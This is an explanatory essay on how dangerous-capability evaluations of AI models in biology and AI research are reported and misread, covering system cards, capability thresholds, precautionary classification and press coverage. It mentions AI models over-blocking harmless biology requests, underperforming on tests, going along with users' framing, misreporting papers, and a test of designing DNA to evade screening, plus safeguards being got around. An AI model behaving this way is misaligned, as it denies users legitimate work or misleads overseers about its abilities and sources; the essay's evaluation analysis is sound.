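# Why one dangerous-capability test result is read in opposite ways, and how to report it so that it is not

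## What these tests measure and where their results are published

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause catastrophic harm, or help a person do it. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before a release, mostly in-house and partly with outside specialists, and publish the results with their conclusions about safety. Outside evaluators, campaigners and journalists read the same results and often reach opposite conclusions. Careless reading explains some of this, but careful readers also disagree, because a score does not by itself imply a conclusion and companies often leave out part of the reasoning that connects the two.

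The practice rests on both promises and law. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, traces it to the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company policies have also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

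### Why biology, and why AI research

Few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, and that scarcity is a protection. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025) warned that AI models could make these skills common and make it easy for novices to get help, in the worst case with starting a pandemic. Cai works at SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released to vetted users that September, describes weapons production as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. The danger lies more in help with this long process than in any single answer, so Anthropic's testers study whether a model can help someone through many steps. Anthropic has two thresholds, one for help with known weapons (CB-1) and one for replacing the rare experts needed for a new weapon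 (CB-2).

The case for testing AI research is less obvious because the harm is indirect. A model that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results could speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that faster AI research alone could bring on every other threat in the policy "very quickly", leaving less time to prepare safeguards. The policy's threshold nominally also covers automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development. Of these fields, Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because it probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and partly because it is easier to assess.

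### The kinds of evidence

Companies draw on six main kinds of evidence.

- In a question set, the model answers written questions and testers score the answers. For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), testers describe a laboratory problem and ask which factors to change.
- In an agent task, the model works through a longer job with tools, such as writing a script that carries out one biological procedure.
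- In a trial with human participants, people attempt a task with the model's help, and testers compare them with people who lack it.
- For expert ratings, specialists work with the model and grade its help on a fixed scale.
- In a staff survey, a company asks its own researchers how much the model speeds up their work, or whether it could replace them.
- To measure its own progress, a company tracks how fast its successive models improve and whether AI explains any quickening.

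The last two are used mainly for AI research, and the trials and ratings mainly for biology. Question sets and agent tasks are used for both.

These kinds of evidence can suggest different conclusions about the same model. On the VCT, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, where human experts had averaged 0.221. On two agent tasks in virology it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. The biologists who worked with the model were less impressed. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert, their median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. A campaigner could quote the VCT result and a company spokesman the biologists' median, both accurately. The results differ partly because a question set isolates one skill,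 as Cai says a good test should, whereas the experts judged help across a whole scenario. By December 2025, models were also scoring near the maximum on many of SecureBio's biology tests, so those tests could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.

Three terms recur in arguments over such results. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A baseline is whatever testers compare a score with, such as the performance of people who have only the internet, human experts or an earlier model. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training.

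The word "uplift" is easily applied to results that do not measure it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a partner organised an exercise in which biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is evidence that the model narrows the gap between generalist and specialist. But every team had the model, so the exercise had no baseline from which to calculate uplift. The closest substitute was the participants' own opinion, with seven of nine judging the task impossible without the model.

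Elicitation matters because a model can score low on a task it is able to do. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and on a biology test a refusal looks like a failure. Testers get around this by using a helpful-only model, a version without that training. Anthropic took several of its Mythos 5.1 biology scores from such a version and found that it still occasionally refused or underperformed.

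### System cards and risk reports

A system card, also called a model card or model report, is the document a company publishes with a new model to report its test results and safety conclusions. The Mythos 5.1 system card is more than 200 pages long, and most of those pages cover matters other than catastrophic risk. Company staff write most of the card on a deadline. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure to meet commercial release schedules.

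Outside evaluators contribute passages to system cards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the AI-research abilities of Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) relied primarily on what Anthropic supplied (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee) and on background from earlier models, and added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR (2026) discloses the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2, the successor released in November. An outside assessment in a system card is therefore a second opinion based largely on the company's own data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that the company now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's.

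A risk report covers all of a company's models together. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The public version may omit trade secrets or hazardous detail, but Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. A risk report also contains more argument than a system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight numbered claims that misaligned models pose limited risk, so critics can dispute each claim separately. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. When METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, it had five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

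Readers who confuse the two kinds of scope can find contradictions that aren't there. In its card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the company's threshold for AI research. A day later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

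### How a safety policy uses the results

A company's safety policy connects test results to safeguards. It lists capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required, and the safeguards for each. At CB-1, for instance, Anthropic plans for automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges, controlled exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains its two levels: High, where a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, where it could open new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at Critical needs them during development too. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another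 version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

These policies have loosened in one respect. As GovAI's analysis recounts, Anthropic at first promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it now commits unilaterally only to its own plans.

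Test results rarely show clearly which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its AI-research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When companies cannot show that a model is below a threshold, they often make a precautionary classification, treating the model as if it had crossed. Anthropic did this with CB-1 for several models. OpenAI did something similar in cybersecurity when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in one model. A headline saying that the model "reached" the Critical level would overstate OpenAI's finding.

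The threshold doesn't determine the decision either. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but still restricted its use for sensitive biology research, as it had with the previous Mythos model. In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of a large increase in capabilities. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of all new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

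### From score to conclusion

To get from a test score to a decision, a reader needs to know what the score is compared with, how uncertain it is, how well the test elicited the model's abilities, how relevant the result is to real harm, and what threshold applies. The VCT result for Mythos 5.1 can illustrate these steps.

The score of 0.58 means little until it is compared with the experts' 0.221, or with the 0.59 of the earlier Mythos 5 and the 0.55 of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Uncertainty determines which of those comparisons are reliable. Anthropic had recently updated its version of the test, and under the old one Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, which reverses their order. Gaps of a few hundredths therefore don't reliably show which model knows more virology, but the gap between the models and the experts is far too wide for a software change to explain. The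 elicitation question is which version of the model took the test and whether it was refusing.

The test's relevance is harder to judge, because answering questions about laboratory virology is different from doing the work. Anthropic has raised a similar doubt about another of its tests, in which a model designs DNA fragments to get past screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The company is increasingly concerned that a good score on that test doesn't reliably show whether the designs would function biologically, and it intends to retire it. Anthropic concluded from all its biology evidence that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold, and it decided to release the general-access version with the existing protections.

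Published results often omit one or more of these links, which leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. Suppose a company reports only that, in a trial, participants with internet access averaged 20 points out of 100 on a test of laboratory planning, while participants who also had the model averaged 28, or 1.4 times as high.

A virologist wonders how much difference 28 points would make in a real laboratory. From experience with similar tests, she assumes that plans scoring below 80 fail in practice, so she concludes that the model gives novices no meaningful help.

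A statistician worries that the gap could be due to chance. He assumes twelve people in each group and a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average) of 15 points. Even if the model made no difference, chance would then produce a gap of eight points or more, in either direction, about one time in five. He concludes that the trial is inconclusive and that the company should run a larger one.

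A professional model tester has seen trials in which participants got an hour of practice with a model that refused half their requests. She assumes the same happened here, so she treats 1.4 as a lower bound on what the model can do and concludes that the company should act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

All three reasoned sensibly from the same two averages, but each had to fill a gap in the company's report with an ordinary assumption. The virologist made one about relevance, the statistician about uncertainty, and the tester about elicitation. The company could have confirmed or corrected each assumption in a sentence. If it had, the three might still disagree about what the company should do, but they would be starting from the same finding.

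The following sections start with the decision, the last link in the chain, because people who agree on a finding can still disagree about what to do. They then cover the threshold, the comparison, uncertainty, elicitation and relevance, followed by the measurement of AI's effect on AI research, where several of these links are weak at once.

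## Separating what was found from what should be done

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) tested whether GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, helped people find information about making biological threats. The trial compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. None of the differences passed OpenAI's test for statistical significance, so the company could not rule out chance. It called the result "at most a mild uplift" and "not large enough to be conclusive".

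That week, Gizmodo and DailyAI ran opposite headlines about the result. Gizmodo's was *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon*, and DailyAI's was *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). Neither article quite matched its headline. Gizmodo's writer asked what a few percentage points matter if the outcome is the end of humanity, while DailyAI's told readers that it was not time to panic yet.

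Other writers drew firmer conclusions than OpenAI had. Quartz reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk of helping people create biological threats", though it added that nobody was in the clear. VentureBeat said the researchers had concluded that models like GPT-4 pose no substantial risk, a stronger claim than any in their summary. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, examined the same results and thought they should leave people "more worried than comforted".

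Part of this dispute was about statistics, since the overall gain in accuracy would have counted as significant without a correction that Marcus considered inappropriate. But Marcus also argued that with biological weapons even a tiny effect could change the world, and that one malicious expert would be enough. That argument is about how much harm a mistake would do, and it would be just as strong if the trial had never taken place. OpenAI largely agreed with it, and its researchers wrote in the study that missing a real danger could do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

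### What an inconclusive result leaves open

Headlines about such tests tend to merge three findings.

- "No evidence of danger" means that testers looked for a dangerous ability and did not see it. How much this is worth depends on the search, because a short or weak test often misses an ability that exists.
- "Evidence of no danger" means that testers got results a dangerous model would have been unlikely to produce. A company needs this for a rule-out claim, the claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability.
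- "Cannot rule out danger" means that a dangerous model and a harmless one could both have produced the results.

The GPT-4 trial found no conclusive evidence of danger, but it could not rule danger out either. OpenAI acknowledged that with only 100 participants, the trial could detect only very large effects. Several retellings still treated the result as evidence of no danger. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, although the trial had found a difference that was too small to confirm.

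Specialists do this too. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned readers not to treat the OpenAI trial, or a similar one by the think tank RAND, as conclusive, because both tested planning or finding information, which falls far short of making a weapon. Yet Walsh opens the same article by reporting that both studies concluded that chatbots gave users no advantage, which is not what OpenAI wrote.

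When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. A criminal court acquits if it cannot tell whether a defendant is guilty, and a drug regulator refuses approval if it cannot tell whether a medicine is safe. Neither has misread the evidence. Someone who thinks critics must prove that a model is dangerous will see the GPT-4 trial as a reason to carry on, while someone who thinks OpenAI must prove that it is safe will see the same trial as a reason for safeguards.

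A company can prevent some of this confusion by stating which conclusion it is not drawing. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic wrote that these cases were "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It took them as evidence that state actors of concern were doing research with possible military uses and routinely evading its access controls. A journalist could still write an alarming story about that, but a claim that Claude was already helping to build weapons would contradict the company's statement.

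### From ruling danger out to assuming it

Until the spring of 2025, the leading companies generally claimed that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it then called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic explained that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop biological weapons. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code on its own. Google DeepMind and xAI soon conceded that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities as well. All four companies now relied on safeguards rather than on the claim that their models lacked these abilities.

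The argument for precautionary classification, or assuming the worst when in doubt, is that waiting could allow harm to occur. In a June 2025 post quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a further reason. Earlier models had been close to the High threshold, and ChatGPT Agent was slightly better. Each recent improvement looked minor, but OpenAI believed that a series of them could take a model past the threshold. A company that waited for one unmistakable jump might therefore miss the crossing.

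A company that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to show that the model is weak, but it does have to show that its safeguards hold. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, the British government's AI institute found seven general-purpose ways around the safeguards, and OpenAI patched them. Those seven attacks matter more for judging whether the safeguards hold than most of the biology scores do.

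### How "treated as" became "is"

OpenAI decided to treat the launch of ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed enough to justify both the decision and the caveat. ChatGPT Agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It beat earlier models on a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert's 42%. Seven outside experts saw potential for significant uplift, especially for graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

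In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid…*, published in Fortune the next day, Nolan (2025) wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had said only that the model might do so. The article also quotes two OpenAI employees who contradict its headline. One of them, Boaz Barak, said the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to do severe harm.

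Barak also called the risk "very real" and said that releasing the model without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". These remarks are consistent once the finding is separated from the decision. Barak was unsure what the model could do but thought the possibility serious enough to justify safeguards. A journalist who quotes only one of the remarks can make Barak sound either alarmed or doubtful.

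Press coverage dropped more of the qualification. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) kept "might" and "treating" in the text but left both out of the headline. Five months later, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented the precaution as a measurement, recalling that ChatGPT Agent "did indeed rate 'high'" on OpenAI's risk levels. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* also erred in the reassuring direction, reporting no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe harm. OpenAI's statement was about what the model could do, and the absence of past harm from a product launched that week would be weak evidence about that.

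In OpenAI's framework, "High" describes a level of capability, but Axios and IBTimes UK both reported it as a level of risk. A very capable model behind effective safeguards may pose little risk, which is the argument for releasing it. OpenAI made this mistake easier by using "High" both for models that have reached the threshold and for models it only treats as if they had.

### What each reader was trying to decide

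People who worked from the same system card were often answering different questions. OpenAI had to decide whether to launch a product and with what protections. If it had read the results as reassuring, it could have saved money on filters and avoided frustrating biologists with legitimate questions. The alarming reading justified the filters, and a reputation for being capable did not hurt the product. Precautionary wording let OpenAI launch without first answering a question that its tests could not settle.

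Journalists had to choose what to report from a long technical document to people who might read only the headline. An alarming story warns the public and attracts readers, and a reassuring one corrects hype. Both are worthwhile, but neither has much room for a qualifier like "treated as".

*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an article in the policy newsletter Transformer, considered whether society could rely on voluntary precautions. It highlighted the four correct answers in ten and the experts' view that the model might compress days of research into minutes. It briefly mentioned that the model did less well elsewhere, and left out the errors that could cause months of delay. It used the strong results to argue that the public was depending on the "good graces" of AI companies, which supports the case for regulation. A reassuring account of OpenAI's conduct was also useful, because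 the article could contrast it with that of xAI, which had just released a model with no safety information.

Biosecurity advisers wanted other companies to copy good practice. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, which Teran wrote for the nonprofit NTI, praised OpenAI for acting "even without definitive evidence of risk". For Teran, the weakness of the evidence counted in OpenAI's favor. Teran did have doubts about how well the safeguards would resist attempts to get around them, how qualified researchers would get access, and how fast OpenAI could spot a malicious user.

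Some readers suspect worse motives. Anders (2024) raised the possibility in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* that OpenAI was playing down the danger because of pressure from American lawmakers. Walsh noted that companies will appear to have a conflict of interest as long as they fund their own studies, though outside researchers often lack access to the unreleased models they would need. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is little help in predicting what a company will say. A year and a half after the GPT-4 trial, OpenAI was stressing the danger of its own product, and a cynic could explain that too. Checking whether the conclusion follows from the results is more useful than guessing why the company drew it.

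### The missing explanation

Readers often cannot check whether a company's conclusions follow from its test scores. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores and conclusions but rarely explained how they got from one to the other.

OpenAI's o3 came close to the top score on one biology test and matched or beat experts on three more. OpenAI placed it just short of the High threshold without saying what result would have put it over. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its thresholds of concern and repeatedly noted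 that it was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of testing too weakly, which would mean the models were more capable than their published scores indicated.

The best reply is that high scores on written questions are poor evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon. OpenAI had made a similar point about GPT-4, arguing that bioterrorism was rare even though step-by-step methods could already be found with a quick internet search, so something other than information was probably limiting it. The experts who tried ChatGPT Agent likewise thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement. A model might therefore outscore virologists on written questions and still be of little use to a novice, in which case the companies' conclusions were right.

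The scores were also less reliable than they first appeared. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol test, one point above the median expert. In the ChatGPT Agent card, it reported a lower score for o3 after removing more of the effect of answers found online, and no model reached the expert median.

These points are a better defense of the companies' conclusions than of their failure to explain how they reached them. Even if high scores do not show that a model is dangerous, they do not show that it is safe, so the companies must have based their rule-out claims on other evidence or reasoning. Outsiders cannot assess it until the companies publish it. Stein-Perlman asked only for an account of how each company interprets its results and what would change its conclusions.

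Precautionary classification partly answers this complaint, because a company that claims only to be uncertain has less to prove, but it still has to explain why it is uncertain. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*, Ho and Berg quoted Anthropic's statement that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4 and asked how the company had reached that conclusion. If a company never describes what it would take to rule out the danger, outsiders cannot tell whether a later decision to drop the precaution is based on new evidence or convenience.

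### The same evidence, two decisions

Even a complete explanation would leave some disagreements in place. For example, suppose a model gets a low score on a biology test, and that harmless models score that low 80% of the time and dangerous ones 40% of the time (the numbers are invented). The result is half as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, so it halves the odds that this model is dangerous.

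Before the test, a sceptic thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. The test result halves those odds to 1 to 8, or one chance in nine, which is 11%. A pessimist started at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. Halving those gives 3 to 4, or three chances in seven, which is 43%. Both accept the test result and have done the sums correctly.

Suppose the pessimist and the sceptic both believe that missing a real danger is three times as bad as restricting a harmless model. If *p* is the probability of danger, releasing the model without restrictions has an expected loss of 3 × *p*, and restricting it has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 25%, so restricting is the better choice when *p* is higher. The pessimist, who puts *p* at 43%, restricts the model, and the sceptic, who puts it at 11%, does not.

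Each would have made the same choice without the test. Only someone whose estimate started between 25% and 40% would have changed course because of it. Persuading the pessimist would take three independent results of this strength, which would lower their estimate to 27% after the second and 16% after the third. Three tests that share a weakness would count for less, so a company that wants to change minds should say how far its tests overlap.

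Beliefs about how bad each mistake is can divide people in the same way. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as restricting needlessly, restriction is right when the probability of danger is above 9%, so both people should restrict. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and neither should.

Real starting probabilities differ about as widely as the invented ones. Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The other 30% did not say so. No system card will bring the two groups to the same starting probability.

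The burden restrictions place on harmless work is easier to change. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they had stopped too many harmless requests. Anthropic still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

In the example, suppose that a narrower filter protects just as well but makes needless restriction 85% less harmful. A missed danger is then twenty times as harmful as a needless restriction, and the probability of danger needed to justify the filter falls to about 5%. The sceptic, who still puts that probability at 11%, would now accept the filter, although the two still disagree about how dangerous the model is. Virologists might object that most of the remaining harm falls on them.

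Good reporting can establish the finding, which in this example is the low score and how often dangerous and harmless models would get one. It cannot establish how worried a reader should have been before the test, or how many blocked experiments are worth one prevented attack. But a company can publish how likely it thought the model was to be dangerous and what harms it weighed in making its decision, even as rough ranges. Critics would then know whether they disagree with the company's evidence, starting assumptions or priorities.

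## Setting a threshold that a result can be seen to cross

Safety policies are meant to settle such choices in advance by tying safeguards to capability thresholds. Outsiders can check whether a company followed its policy only if they can tell from the published results whether a model reached the threshold. For biology, they usually can't, because companies state their thresholds in words and most of their tests produce numbers.

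### What the words of CB-1 and CB-2 leave open

Anthropic defines both of its thresholds in the Mythos 5.1 system card. A model has reached CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploy them. A model has reached CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could take a new weapon from design to deployment without recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

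These definitions at least concern the harm that people fear. But suppose that a group of novices has one chance in 10,000 of making a working weapon, and that a model raises it to one in 1,000 (the numbers are invented). The group is now ten times as likely to succeed, but it would still fail 999 times in 1,000. Whether this is significant help depends on how many such groups exist and how much harm one success would do, which a test would not show even if it measured both chances perfectly.

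"Functionally substitute" is also hard to apply, because a model might do most of a specialist's job well and one part of it badly. A specialist answers questions, suggests approaches and notices mistakes that would waste a year. In the crop-disease exercise, Anthropic's partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that generalist biologists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. But the specialists still saw things that the model missed, such as a trade-off that arises when several resistance genes act on connected pathways. The wording of CB-2 allows one reader to conclude that the model substituted for the specialist, because it did so in most respects, and another to conclude that it did not, because spotting this kind of problem is what a specialist is for.

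OpenAI's High threshold has the same weakness. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, OpenAI defines it as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and "meaningfully" is no easier to measure than "significantly".

Anthropic also varies its own wording. In the card's executive summary, it describes CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background "synthesize a known weapon". This version leaves out deployment and the potential for catastrophe, so a journalist who reads only the summary will think CB-1 is easier to meet than it is.

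### Three lines that readers confuse

When people argue about whether a model "crossed the line", they may have different lines in mind.

- A benchmark of notable capability is a line on a single test. A score above it is a warning sign.
- A capability threshold, such as CB-1, is a line in the company's policy. The company judges from all its evidence whether a model has crossed it.
- The action point is where the company really does something, such as adding filters or restricting access.

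The card's wording makes the first two easy to confuse. Anthropic calls the 0.80 line on its virology tasks a benchmark in the text and a "notable-capability threshold" in the chart's caption. A reader who sees Mythos 5.1 above a dashed line that the caption calls a threshold could reasonably think the model has crossed a threshold in the safety policy.

Readers can't infer Anthropic's verdict on the policy thresholds from its actions either. The restrictions on Mythos 5.1 in sensitive biology research, for example, did not mean that the model had crossed CB-2. For CB-1, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and left its verdict vague. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". A few pages later, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than models it has "conservatively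 treated" as passing it. After the automated test results, it says only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A reader could accurately quote any of these statements, and all three lead to the same safeguards.

Anthropic explains this by saying that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place. That is sensible if the threshold exists only to trigger the safeguards. But governments and biosecurity researchers also want to know what models can do, and they get a vaguer answer just when models gain the ability.

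### The Mythos 5.1 results

The biology results look like this when set against their lines.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA screening | "Low concern": all 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |
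| RNA prediction and design | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants; a higher line at the best participant | Above the 75th percentile |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Better |
| Expert ratings of uplift, 0 to 4 | None | Median of 2 from the biologists |

In the RNA task, the model gets a set of sequences with measured scores, without being told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, which developed the task with Anthropic, had already given it to 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on the task eight times. One attempt at prediction beat the best human, but the higher line applies to the model's average. Anthropic reports only that the model passed the lower line.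 It then concludes that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that it passed both.

The virus-shell task uses harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. The model predicts whether altered versions of the shell will still assemble, and it passes if, using only its own knowledge, it does better than a simple use of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. The task has no human score for comparison.

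On the screening test, "low concern" is a strangely high bar, because a model that succeeded with nine of the ten pathogens would not reach it, although an attacker needs only one. Anthropic doubts whether high-scoring designs would work, and also warns that the grading may reject some working designs. It concludes that the models can get around some screening criteria but can't do the whole task reliably.

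A worried reader of these pages starts with the statement that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The model passed both virology thresholds and beat the expert average on the VCT by a wide margin. It designed sequences about as well as the best people in the job market. Experts who worked out catastrophic scenarios with it rated most of the scenarios feasible, and in the crop-disease exercise the graders could not reliably tell generalists from specialists. This reader thinks that CB-2 must be very close, and suspects Anthropic of looking for reasons not to declare it crossed.

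A reassured reader thinks that Mythos 5.1 is a good research assistant and not much more. None of the experts has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist, and the biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the new model the same or lower. Anthropic also asked its own STEM fellows to try to design a new or enhanced agent, and their plans were only marginally feasible. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and dose figures that were guesses. On the screening test, the model succeeded on one pathogen in ten.

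Both readers have their facts right. The worried reader assumes that enough warning signs on separate tests add up to a policy threshold, but Anthropic has no such rule. The reassured reader uses evidence about CB-2 to dismiss CB-1, even though a model that falls far short of a world-leading virologist can still help a recent graduate copy a known weapon.

The expert ratings are weak evidence about CB-1 because they describe how useful the model was to experts, whereas CB-1 is about people with basic training. Anthropic reports no comparison between such people with Mythos 5.1 and similar people without it. "May cross" is about as much as the results can support, and the executive summary should have used the same words.

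### Why passing the tests does not settle CB-2

Anthropic describes each of the two sequence tasks as "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a model would need the ability tested, along with others, to help design new biological agents. If that is right, a model that fails the RNA task cannot replace the specialists, which rules out CB-2, but a pass can never show that a model has crossed that threshold. Now that Mythos 5.1 has passed, the RNA task no longer helps Anthropic rule CB-2 out.

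Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument about all its automated biology tests, which it considers "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the risk of its Mythos-class models. The tests are short, bounded and chosen to bring out particular abilities, so they may miss the danger from a general improvement that makes all biological research more productive. They may also miss how hard it is to use a model in real research, where even experienced scientists struggle to get the most out of it. Anthropic is probably right about both, though the first reason supports the worried reader and the second the reassured one.

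So the verdict on CB-2 rests on what people saw when they worked with the model. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying.

- The model rarely has new ideas. It recombines published knowledge and tends to arrive at the same design however people prompt it.
- Its strategic judgement is poor. It goes along with the user's framing and offers optimistic plans until someone challenges them.
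- It sometimes misrepresents what published papers found, and only someone who knows the field would notice.
- It gives estimates without hedging, and plans that ignore limits such as the available laboratory space and staff.

This is much better evidence about whether a model can replace a specialist than a score on a sequence task is. Anthropic also discloses that it is modestly less confident in its verdict because it suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version that the red teamers used.

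A more serious difficulty is that CB-2, by definition, assumes a well-resourced team, which would have competent scientists who could challenge the optimistic plans and check the papers. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and that better prompting and software reduced the failures somewhat, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. CB-2 depends on whether good scientists could make up for the model's faults or only a world-leading one could. A list of those faults doesn't settle this, but the crop-disease exercise, in which the generalists did nearly as well as the specialists, came closer to doing so.

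The list of weaknesses can also keep growing. Two come from the assessment of Mythos 5, and red teaming of Mythos 5.1 added the other two. One of the new ones partly replaces an older fault, since the model now almost never invents citations but sometimes misreports real ones. Counting new faults is fair, but testers will probably find some fault in every model, as they would in every human specialist. Anthropic does not say which faults would have to disappear before it declared CB-2 crossed.

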